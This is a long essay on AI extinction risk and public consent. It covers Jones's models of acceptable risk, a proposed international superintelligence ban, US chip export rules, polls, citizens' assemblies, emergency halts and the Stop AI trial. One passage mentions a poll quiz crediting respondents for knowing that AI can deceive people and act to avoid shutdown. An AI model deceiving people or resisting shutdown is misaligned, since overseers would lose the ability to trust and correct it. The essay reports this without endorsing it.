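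One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a few lines of text. Another read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The headlines about catastrophe raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants thought more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result was borderline after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.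 The third and largest experiment showed no such drop.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers stop caring about present harms. But participants can rate both dangers highly, while a committee has limited time, and the hours it spends on superintelligence aren't available for hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The critics could still be right about governments, but they would need evidence from budgets and legislative timetables.

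### How much risk growth could justify

If AI would make people richer and healthier, slowing it would also delay these benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) calculates how much extinction risk those gains would justify.

In his simple model, each year of using advanced AI raises incomes by a proportion g and kills everyone with probability δ. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Another year of AI is then worth the risk as long as

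δ × v ≤ g, or v ≤ g/δ.

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. He assumes that AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, and that δ is 1%. The limit g/δ is then 10, so people should keep using AI until they are rich enough for v to rise from 6 to 10, and then stop.

Getting richer raises v because each extra dollar adds less to a good life, while death still takes all of it away. How quickly v rises depends on γ, which measures aversion to risk. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much. The results are very different:

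| γ | Years of using AI | Rise in income | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

In the first row, v rises with the logarithm of income, so raising v by 4 requires income to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% a year that takes 40 years, and the chance of dying out over 40 years at 1% a year is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. If δ is 2% instead, the limit on v is 5. Since v is already 6, Americans should stop at once, whatever their γ. Jones says he made up both values of δ, so the model can't be used to decide what to do, but it shows how two people with the same estimate of the danger could rationally want opposite policies.

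His second model has a single risk, which everyone faces when AI is launched. These are the highest risks worth taking:

| γ | Incomes grow 10% a year | Incomes become infinite | Incomes grow 10% a year and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of death, because money can raise well-being only up to a limit. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because the possible gain, like the possible loss, is in years of life. Campaigners for a pause can therefore argue more easily against people who promise abundance than against people who promise cures.

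Jones also points out that poor people have more reason to gamble than rich people. Suppose, in his simple model, that γ is 2 and δ is 2%, so that an American with average consumption should want to stop immediately. For someone who lives on $20,000 a year, v is only 2.5, and that person should want about five more years of AI, at a total risk of roughly 10%. A halt that served the first person's interest would damage the second's, although both want to live. This assumes that the growth reaches the poorer person at the same rate, which may be far too generous to AI developers.

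Spending money on safety may be easier to justify than a halt. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, estimates that people would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death. In most of the cases he considers, it is worth spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk, even giving no weight to future generations. For the United States, 1% is around $300 billion a year, whereas Shulman and Thornley's package set aside $10 billion or less for AI over a decade.

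### What a prohibition would forbid

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, have worked out what a ban on superintelligence could look like. Under their plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that imposed these restrictions:

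- Training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.
- Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments would ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement impossible to police. They would check compliance partly through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblowers.
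- Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and chip-making equipment. Anyone caught working towards superintelligence would face sanctions and, if those failed, other measures to disrupt the work.

The limit on training is low enough that it would be illegal to train another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

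The ban on research is the most unusual part, and the researchers regret having to include it. They estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Without limits on research, governments would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers.

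The researchers acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and investors would lose money. Inspections might also leak secrets, and an authoritarian government could misuse the monitoring. They reply that on the present course, between one and ten people might control superintelligence, which would be worse. That is a fair answer to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away or impossible would be accepting a definite burden of monitoring to prevent a speculative concentration of power.

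The ban would also burden some people who are easy to overlook. A university laboratory with 20 chips would have to move them into a monitored facility or give some up. Thousands of researchers, perhaps tens of thousands, would have to avoid certain research questions. The governing council would start with only the United States and China and expand mainly to states with significant power or leverage over AI development. The farmer in Kenya would wait longer for any medicine that depended on more general AI, and her government would probably have no vote on when the ban ended.

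The ban might not end for decades. The researchers' suggested conditions for lifting it include a record of solving AI safety problems over several years and expert agreement that the methods work. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They can't offer an end date because nobody knows how hard the problem is, so people whose work the ban made illegal couldn't know whether they were giving it up for five years or a whole career.

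### Where the burden of a chip rule fell

A much narrower American rule shows who can bear the burden of compute controls. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power (a threshold equivalent to roughly 750 H100s) to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but buyers headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption.

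The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) justifies the rule on national security grounds and describes it as a way to stop Chinese companies renting what they may not import. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) quotes the rule's reason for singling out the five countries, which is a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" of chips to unauthorised places. Because extinction was not the stated reason, the rule is not evidence of how a government worried about extinction would behave, but it does show where the costs of a chip control fall.

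The US chip rule was aimed at Chinese developers, and they expect it to slow them down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, would need a year or more to release one if it lost all its overseas computing power. Z.AI, another Chinese company, is already late with its next large model. One source attributes that partly to American companies' success in stopping rivals from training on their models' answers, and says the chip rule could delay the launch further.

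Malaysia, which wasn't a party to the rivalry, has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports analysts' warnings that closer scrutiny of chips could slow the industry's growth. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the rule could end the whole region's data-centre boom. The US government opened a 60-day public comment period on the day the rule took effect, and Malaysians may comment, though they can't vote out the officials who read the comments.

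Others may have gained. The Business Times also reports that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the rent for Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in November. The rule may not have caused that fall, but it doesn't limit the world's total computing power, so chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent are available to somebody else, possibly an American developer with a more advanced model. Someone worried about extinction should find this discouraging, because the rule slows companies that were behind without restraining the leaders. Still, the rule suggests that chip controls can delay a developer, which a global cap would also need to do.

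### A pause, compute controls and testing rules compared

The three remedies put their costs on different people and make different assumptions about the danger, whoever has the authority to impose them:

| Remedy | Who bears most of the cost | How easy it is to reverse | What it assumes about the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rules | Developers, and users who wait longer for new models | Easy, by changing or dropping the tests | Tests reveal the danger in time |
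| Pause | Leading developers, their investors, and people who would have gained from faster progress | Easy to lift, but nobody gets the lost time back | The danger is near, and the extra time will reduce it |
| Compute controls | Chip makers, data-centre owners and the countries that host them | Slow, because investment moves elsewhere and inspectors keep their powers | Dangerous AI needs many chips |

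Testing rules are usually the cheapest, and a government that thought the risk was small could still defend them if the tests also caught ordinary faults. But much of a test's cost is the same for small and large companies, so testing could help the biggest developers keep out competitors, as Lazar and colleagues feared. If a model can fool its testers, people would pay for the tests and still face the danger.

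A pause needs stronger assumptions, though much weaker ones than a permanent ban does. Jones leaves delay out of his calculations, but his second model can be used to estimate when it is worthwhile. Suppose γ is 2, AI would make incomes grow by 10% a year, and launching it now carries a 5% risk of extinction. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 4.9%. If AI would also halve death rates, the risk has to fall to about 4.4%. A year of serious safety work might well achieve these small reductions.

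For a sceptic who puts the launch risk at 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI this century, a year's pause has to halve the risk to be worthwhile. If AI would also halve death rates, the pause isn't worthwhile even if it removes the risk completely. So someone who expects great medical benefits and little danger can reasonably oppose even a fully effective pause. These calculations also depend on the pause holding, which Bostrom doubts because research could move to less scrupulous developers.

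Compute controls become less effective as algorithms improve. A government that relies on them would have to keep lowering the compute limit or restrict research as well, and either would spread the burden from a few giant companies to universities and small businesses.

A government can lift a pause but can't undo an extinction, and this is often the main argument for acting early. But lifting a pause doesn't bring back people who died during it for lack of a treatment. Inaction may also be hard to reverse even if it doesn't lead to extinction. The four researchers argue that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be far more intrusive. Chips also keep spreading to places where inspectors would struggle to find them.

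Governments could at least decide who pays. By Nozick's reasoning, they would owe investors nothing for stopping an unusually dangerous process. A Malaysian electrician who loses her job because of a cap on chips has a much better claim to compensation, because she endangered nobody and had no say in the rule. Compensating her would make the cap more expensive for the countries that impose it, which would give them a reason to prefer a lighter rule if it worked as well.

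## What would count as public consent to a remedy

Montanaro's defence of self-appointed advocates relies on the idea that people affected by a decision, who would include the Malaysian electrician, should have some say in it. Political theorists call this the *all-affected principle*. In its full form, it also denies a say to anyone the decision doesn't significantly affect.

Rubenstein gives a more exact version of the all-affected principle in *International Non-Governmental Organizations, the All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations* (2024). Only people with basic interests at stake count as affected, and those with more at stake should have more influence. Otherwise a rich American company could demand a say in Mexican environmental policy because the policy slightly reduced its profits. The principle can also exclude groups that have good reasons to help. Oxfam, for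 example, might deserve no influence over the problems it works on, because it is usually an outsider to them. People who campaign against extinction can answer this objection more easily, because they would die too.

Deciding how much say each person should have is harder. Everyone has a lot to lose from extinction, which suggests equal votes. But an electrician could lose her livelihood to a cap on chips, while a retired teacher in Lisbon would lose almost nothing. Their stakes are still nearly equal if the cap would probably save both their lives, but if the danger is tiny, the electrician has far more at stake and should have far more influence. So nobody can work out the right shares without first settling how big the risk is, which is what people disagree about.

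There is also no body in which all eight billion people could vote, and Americans, whose government regulates most of the leading developers, are only about 4% of the world's population. Rubenstein adds that the principle considers only future effects, so it gives no extra weight to a country that did nothing to create a danger. The principle is therefore more useful for identifying whom a procedure leaves out than for counting votes.

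### What each kind of agreement can authorise

Every available procedure leaves somebody out, but some can still authorise more than others:

| Kind of agreement | Who gives it | What it can authorise |
|---|---|---|
| Presumed agreement | Nobody, since someone else infers it | Telling people about a danger |
| Signatures | People who choose to sign | Using the signers' names in support of one text |
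| Opinion polls | A sample of people answering set questions | Claims about what the public thinks |
| Citizens' assemblies | A small group chosen by lot, after hearing evidence | Recommendations, or more if a government has agreed to follow them |
| Legislation | Elected representatives | Compulsion within one country |
| Treaties | Governments | Joint action by the countries that join |

We can presume that people want to be warned about a danger from AI, but not that they agree to a particular remedy. Similarly, the absent neighbour would want to hear about the roof but might not want a particular repair.

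Signatures are easily used to attribute views to people who never expressed them. thezvi declined to sign the 2023 pause letter but was glad at first that it existed, and later called that reaction a mistake. For years afterwards, critics used the letter to claim that anyone worried about advanced AI must have wanted a pause then or must want one now, which was usually false. Supporters can misuse signatures too. In September 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Signers of the October 2025 statement asked for a prohibition that could end, so their signatures don't count as support for a permanent one.

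Only legislation and treaties can normally justify compulsion, and treaties may have less public consent behind them than they appear to. A treaty between the United States and China would cover about a fifth of humanity, and most of those people have never voted in a competitive national election. Such a treaty could still be the only remedy that works, but its negotiators couldn't claim that humanity had agreed to it.

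### The poll behind the October 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute released a poll together with its statement. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute wrote that the public's preference for independent oversight "signals a clear mandate" for caution. "Mandate" is the wrong word, because people who answer a poll aren't giving anyone authority, but their answers are still evidence of what people want.

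*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, covers an online survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that many researchers believed the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only weeks or months, and that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics expected extreme risks.

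When asked how superhuman AI should be developed, 64% of respondents chose one of two cautious answers. About 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and the other 34% would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Another 16% were ambiguous, and 16% would let companies develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

The institute publicised a different figure, 5%, as the share who supported "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". That figure covers only people who chose "as quickly as possible" and leaves out those content with normal business processes, which is arguably a better description of the status quo. Max Tegmark went further in the press release by Hardin, claiming that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That counts everyone who was ambiguous or unsure as an opponent. The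 64% is a strong result by itself, and comparing it with 16% would have weakened the institute's case only slightly.

Respondents who knew more about AI were more cautious. Among those who scored highly on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% gave one of the two cautious answers, compared with 49% of those with low scores. This counts against the idea that only people who know little about AI are worried. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so the quiz partly measured whether they had heard worrying news about AI.

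The poll is less informative about which remedy people want. When asked about several approaches separately, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe, so at least 37% must have supported both. Someone can find both policies acceptable without being confused, as the engineer, the nurse and the diplomat did with all three of theirs. But a campaigner for a pause and a campaigner for testing rules could each cite majority support, mostly from the same people.

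### Polls that mention a price

Many poll questions don't mention anything people would have to give up. For example, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of Americans favoured a pause in August 2025. The question attributed the idea to "some experts" and mentioned no drawbacks. In September 2026, according to Common Dreams, 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported Sanders and Casar's proposal. Bryson Gillette also polled 1,000 registered voters that month, and *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The figure was 64% in 2025, but the sample and question were different, so the drop doesn't show that opposition has fallen.

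A few surveys have asked about trade-offs. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation, even if the United States might lose its lead over China as a result. Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between packages of policies and so couldn't have everything they wanted. Respondents generally put safety ahead of innovation and preferred international rules to national ones. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that a majority supported binding oversight however the question was framed, and that 86% supported a guaranteed off switch, though the institute campaigns for such rules.

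These results undermine the claim that people want safety only when it requires no sacrifice. But they are mostly about regulation, and someone who accepts a national disadvantage to get stricter rules may not accept a global ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. RAND surveyed 2,000 Americans and reported the result in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. If that majority and Swartz's both exist, some people must hold both views, and a pollster can elicit either one by asking about it.

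To test consent to a prohibition, pollsters would have to describe the prohibition, its drawbacks and an alternative. They might ask whether people would support a ten-year ban on training more capable AI if it delayed some new medicines and cost their household $500 a year, or whether they would rather have compulsory safety tests. Even a large majority for the ban wouldn't authorise it, but legislators would know that voters had considered more than the danger of AI.

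### Buy-in to lift a ban but not to impose one

The October 2025 statement makes scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in" conditions for lifting a prohibition, but not for imposing one.

There is a good case for this asymmetry. When the public is split, either the prohibition stays or development goes ahead, so any rule has to favour one side. Häggström's taxi passengers don't have to win a vote before telling the driver not to jump the bridge, because the driver needs their consent. Similarly, a company must show that a new drug is safe before selling it, and nobody has to poll the public to keep an untested drug off the market. Russell seems to have meant something like this when he described the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures. The signatories also can't impose a prohibition themselves, so a legislature would normally have to vote for it first.

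But a prohibition would also burden researchers and patients, as well as refusing a risk. And drug regulators get their powers from laws that a legislature has passed and can repeal by an ordinary vote, whereas the statement would require more than that to lift the ban. If "strong" buy-in means 60% support, then 41% of the public could keep a prohibition in place, even if no majority had ever wanted it. Scientists would also have a veto, so the ban would stay if 90% of the public wanted to lift it but experts disagreed about safety. The statement also doesn't specify which public has to agree. Counting only Americans would give the farmer in Kenya no say, and no one has yet built a way to ask everyone in the world.

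The asymmetry therefore seems fair for a short halt, when most of the danger comes from going ahead, and much less fair for a prohibition that could last for decades. The institute could have asked for public buy-in both to impose the prohibition and to lift it. Its own poll suggests that this would have carried little risk, at least in the United States.

### Forty people in Lausanne

Polls mostly record what people think before they have had much time to consider a subject. Citizens' assemblies are meant to fix this by having people chosen by lot hear evidence and argue before making recommendations. Deliberative polls are similar, but they measure opinions before and after discussion. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that a deliberative poll reveals a hypothetical will, what the public *would* think if better informed, and that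 participants still choose among options fixed in advance.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that the centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, ran with the University of Geneva in French-speaking Switzerland. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 offered to attend, and the organisers used a weighted draw to pick 40 of them who matched the population on age, sex, education and political views. The 40 members met for four days in November 2025, heard from experts and two members of parliament, voted on which issues mattered most, and drafted 20 proposals.

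The members' proposals included a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, retraining for people who lose their jobs, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a task force against cybercrime. None of the proposals was about extinction or a pause, though the members did say they didn't want AI making decisions in their place. On average, they viewed AI more favourably by the end.

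A critic of extinction warnings could fairly point out that forty ordinary people, free to choose their own priorities, did not make extinction one of them. But 63% of those who answered the earlier questionnaire were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The opening lecture covered AI's history, how it works, the resources it needs and Swiss projects. If nobody presented the case for a near-term takeover, the members can't have rejected it. The same centre organised the event, helped to fund it and supplied the main expert. Members rated its neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they couldn't easily judge arguments they hadn't heard. All this happened a year before Christiano's warning, when AI was much less capable.

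Other exercises don't establish a public verdict on extinction either. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. The Collective Intelligence Project gathered views from 1,103 people in 69 countries but warns that this was not a representative poll.

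People have tried to sample humanity roughly, though nobody could do it perfectly. Democracy Without Borders' *Global Civic Assembly to deliberate on food systems and climate change* describes plans for an assembly of 105 people from around the world. Each member would represent about 76 million people, so Kenya would average less than one seat.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for a global assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to help slow the AI race. Landemore and Tang compare the race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each hunter would prefer a share of the stag to a hare, but will chase a hare if he expects the others to leave. Likewise, they argue, companies and countries would rather slow down together than race, but need assurance that their rivals will slow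 down too. That assurance requires verification and a witness whom every side believes, and evaluators hired by one company can't reassure its rivals.

This works only if every major player would prefer the joint slowdown to winning the race. A government that would rather win would need more than assurance to slow down. An assembly is also badly suited to checking whether a laboratory has kept its word. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that diagnosing a technical incident takes speed, expertise and sometimes secret information, whereas assemblies are good at judging how much risk a society should accept. So an assembly might set the acceptable risk, and inspectors could report whether anyone had exceeded it.

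### Support won by anger about jobs

Campaigners might win a ban sooner with support from people who want one for reasons other than survival. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred propose using anger about job losses to win that support. They are responding to philosophers who suggested letting AI accidents happen and using them to build support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred think accidents are too unpredictable, and that the first serious one might come too late. Rapid automation could anger workers in many countries at once, and unions could press governments to freeze AI at a level that no longer threatened jobs. The freeze would "incidentally" protect people from extinction.

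The shock has to be fast, because people who lose their jobs gradually may find new ones or blame themselves. So the plan might mean supporting faster automation at first, and opposing measures that would soften the shock, such as a universal basic income. Some members of the AI safety community would speed up automation while others organised the workers it hurt. Sterri and Skjelbred call such strategies "at the very least, ethically dubious". They consider this one less bad than exploiting accidents, because they think people generally accept that firms may replace workers with machines. They admit that the plan might fail if the public found out about it.

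That admission is a strong objection to the plan as a way to get consent. If workers would withdraw their support for the ban on learning that the organisers had helped to put them out of work, they haven't agreed to it in any useful sense. A surgeon who secretly makes a patient ill hasn't obtained proper consent to the operation, even if the patient signs the form and the operation works.

An honest version is much easier to defend. Campaigners could tell unions that they fear extinction, and the unions could reply that they care about wages. Most laws pass with the votes of people who support them for different reasons, and are still legitimate. But the support covers only what both groups want. If researchers found a way to make AI safe, the campaigners might want to lift the ban, while the workers would have just as much reason to keep it. Sterri and Skjelbred worry that a labour movement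 might even block research on AI safety because it could lead to systems that replace people. And a law that stopped companies using AI at work would protect jobs but leave companies free to develop more dangerous models.

Opposition to data centres already raises this problem. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) cites a Fox News poll in which 70% of voters opposed building an AI data centre in their community. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new data centres, which Sanders's office presented as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". But RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* reports that when a survey asked about people's main concerns, 18% named water, 18% named energy and only 14% named a negative view of AI itself. Someone worried about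 water may be satisfied if the company builds in another state, which does nothing to prevent extinction. Their vote can help pass a moratorium, but campaigners can't cite it as agreement that AI might kill everyone.

### Nineteen days in June

Elected governments can also act without public deliberation. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes an example from that summer. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the government's request.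 The article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

In one respect this had a better claim to legitimacy than any petition, because voters had elected the president, Congress had passed the export-control laws, and Anthropic could have challenged the order in court. But Congress never voted on whether the government should license AI models, and The Information reported that by early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults polled in September held that view, but only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI, and 39% trusted neither party to handle it well.

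In Estlund's comparison with a jury, the public got the verdict in June without the trial. That may be acceptable for nineteen days, but it would be a poor basis for a permanent system. Officials who can withdraw a model without giving reasons can also restore it without giving any, which should worry people who think the danger is real.

### When there is no time to ask

The June restrictions also weaken the objection that there is no time for consent. A government can act first and consult afterwards, as long as the first measure is temporary. The objection is serious because delay is risky. If Christiano is right that the risk of a takeover in the coming year is about 10%, and it is spread evenly, a government that consulted for 90 days before acting would accept a risk of about 2.6% in the meantime.

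Some kinds of consultation are also fast. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes asking hundreds of millions of people about AI through chatbots they already use. She thinks this could produce draft principles within months. Live online deliberation would then improve the draft, and national assemblies, referendums and a global assembly could later amend or replace it. As precedents, she cites Anthropic's use of an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week, and a Meta project in which nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries deliberated online.

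Landemore concedes that the first stage would have limited legitimacy. People who don't use chatbots would have no say, and AI models tend to flatten differences between cultures when they summarise opinions. The companies that want permission to build superintelligence would also run the consultation about it. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. That is a good reason to start with an imperfect process, but it doesn't justify letting AI companies summarise the public's views without outside checks.

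Xiyue suggests having an assembly set the limits of emergency action in advance, as another way to save time. Officials could then act quickly within those limits, and an assembly could review afterwards whether they had kept to them.

A government could combine these ideas in a measure that expires unless legislators renew it. For example, officials might halt the largest training runs for 90 days and publish their reasons immediately. The legislature would have to vote to extend the halt by six months, and again for each later extension. During the first 90 days, an assembly could hear from people who fear a takeover, people who think the risk is tiny, and people whose jobs or treatments depend on AI. The initial halt would give everyone more time to respond if the danger is real, but would delay developers and patients by about three months if it isn't.

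If a restriction has an expiry date, its supporters have to keep winning votes to renew it, whereas under the October 2025 statement its opponents would have to win agreement to end it. Expiry suits a restriction that rests on a disputed estimate of the risk. But legislators often renew emergency powers out of habit. Congress gave sixteen of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions an expiry date, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. Legislators would find it harder to treat renewal as a formality if officials had said beforehand what evidence would justify it.

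A halt could also end too suddenly. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that if a ban covers only the use of AI, developers will keep building more powerful systems and release them all at once when it ends. An emergency measure would therefore have to cover training too. If the legislature voted a month before the expiry date, companies and safety researchers would have time to prepare for the result.

An American halt of this kind still wouldn't give the Malaysian electrician a vote, but she would know when it was due to end, and her government and employer would know the deadline for objecting.

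## Whether the danger can justify breaking the law

In February 2025, a few activists from Stop AI tried to shut OpenAI's doors. The small San Francisco Bay Area group wants a permanent, worldwide ban on developing AI. Governments can order an emergency halt, but none seemed likely to at the time. Private citizens normally have no authority to close somebody else's business, but the *necessity defence* makes an exception for people who commit a crime to prevent a greater and imminent harm. It requires no mandate, so a passer-by may break down a stranger's door to reach a child in a fire. Someone who thinks AI is about to kill everyone has an obvious reason to claim this defence.

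Campaigners disagree about whether to break the law. Fortune (2026) reports that another campaign group, PauseAI, explicitly rejects even peaceful law-breaking. Holly Elmore, who founded its American branch, said she kicked out Stop AI's founders.

### The chain on OpenAI's doors

On Saturday 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters shut and sat down in front of them. KQED reports that the offices were closed that day. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS*, police told the protesters that they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and officers cut the chain.

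One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years. Prosecutors charged her with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse.

Kaufmyn and her two co-defendants didn't deny blocking the doors. In November 2025, a member of their defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The court quashed it in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. When her trial opened, Kaufmyn still hoped to reissue the subpoena. She said her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would argue necessity.

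In June 2026, the jury convicted her on all four counts. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and fines she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan said that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment problems, but the District Attorney's statement lists it among the convictions. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, which interviewed Kaufmyn in jail that August, describes her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI development.

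Neither the District Attorney's statement nor Gazetteer SF's coverage makes clear whether Begert let the jury consider necessity. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), an Israeli news report, says the jurors weren't persuaded that the fear justified breaking the law. That could mean they considered the defence and rejected it, or it could be a loose description of a guilty verdict. Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness at Kaufmyn's trial, so the jury probably heard something about the danger, but a judge can hear experts and still keep the defence from the jury. Russell had less freedom in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where a federal judge barred testimony about extinction, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*.

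Stop AI had said the trial would be the first time that "a jury of normal people" considered the threat of extinction. Kaufmyn was surprised by the verdict, given Russell's testimony. But the jurors could have believed everything Russell told them and still thought she should have moved to the pavement, so neither a conviction nor an acquittal would be evidence about AI.

### Six conditions in California

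California's standard jury instruction on necessity, CALCRIM No. 3403, requires the defendant to prove six things, each as more likely than not:

- She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
- She had no adequate legal alternative.
- Her act didn't create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
- She actually believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
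- A reasonable person would have believed so too.
- She hadn't substantially contributed to the emergency.

Kaufmyn could meet some of these conditions fairly easily. She hadn't helped to build the technology. A chained door can trap people in a fire, but a chain on a closed office is a very small danger next to extinction. Her sincerity is also hard to doubt. In November 2025 she said she believed there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", and asked what anyone else would do if they believed that. From jail she also complained about surveillance and job losses, but someone can sincerely protest for several reasons at once.

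The emergency is much harder to prove. A harm that may come within three years isn't an emergency in the ordinary sense. Her co-defendant Guido Reichstadter made a better argument, that humanity was approaching a cliff and "no one knows how close that edge is". On this view, the emergency comes at the last chance to prevent the harm, which may be long before the harm itself. If a lorry is about to leave a factory with poisoned flour, the emergency is today, even if nobody will eat the flour for a month.

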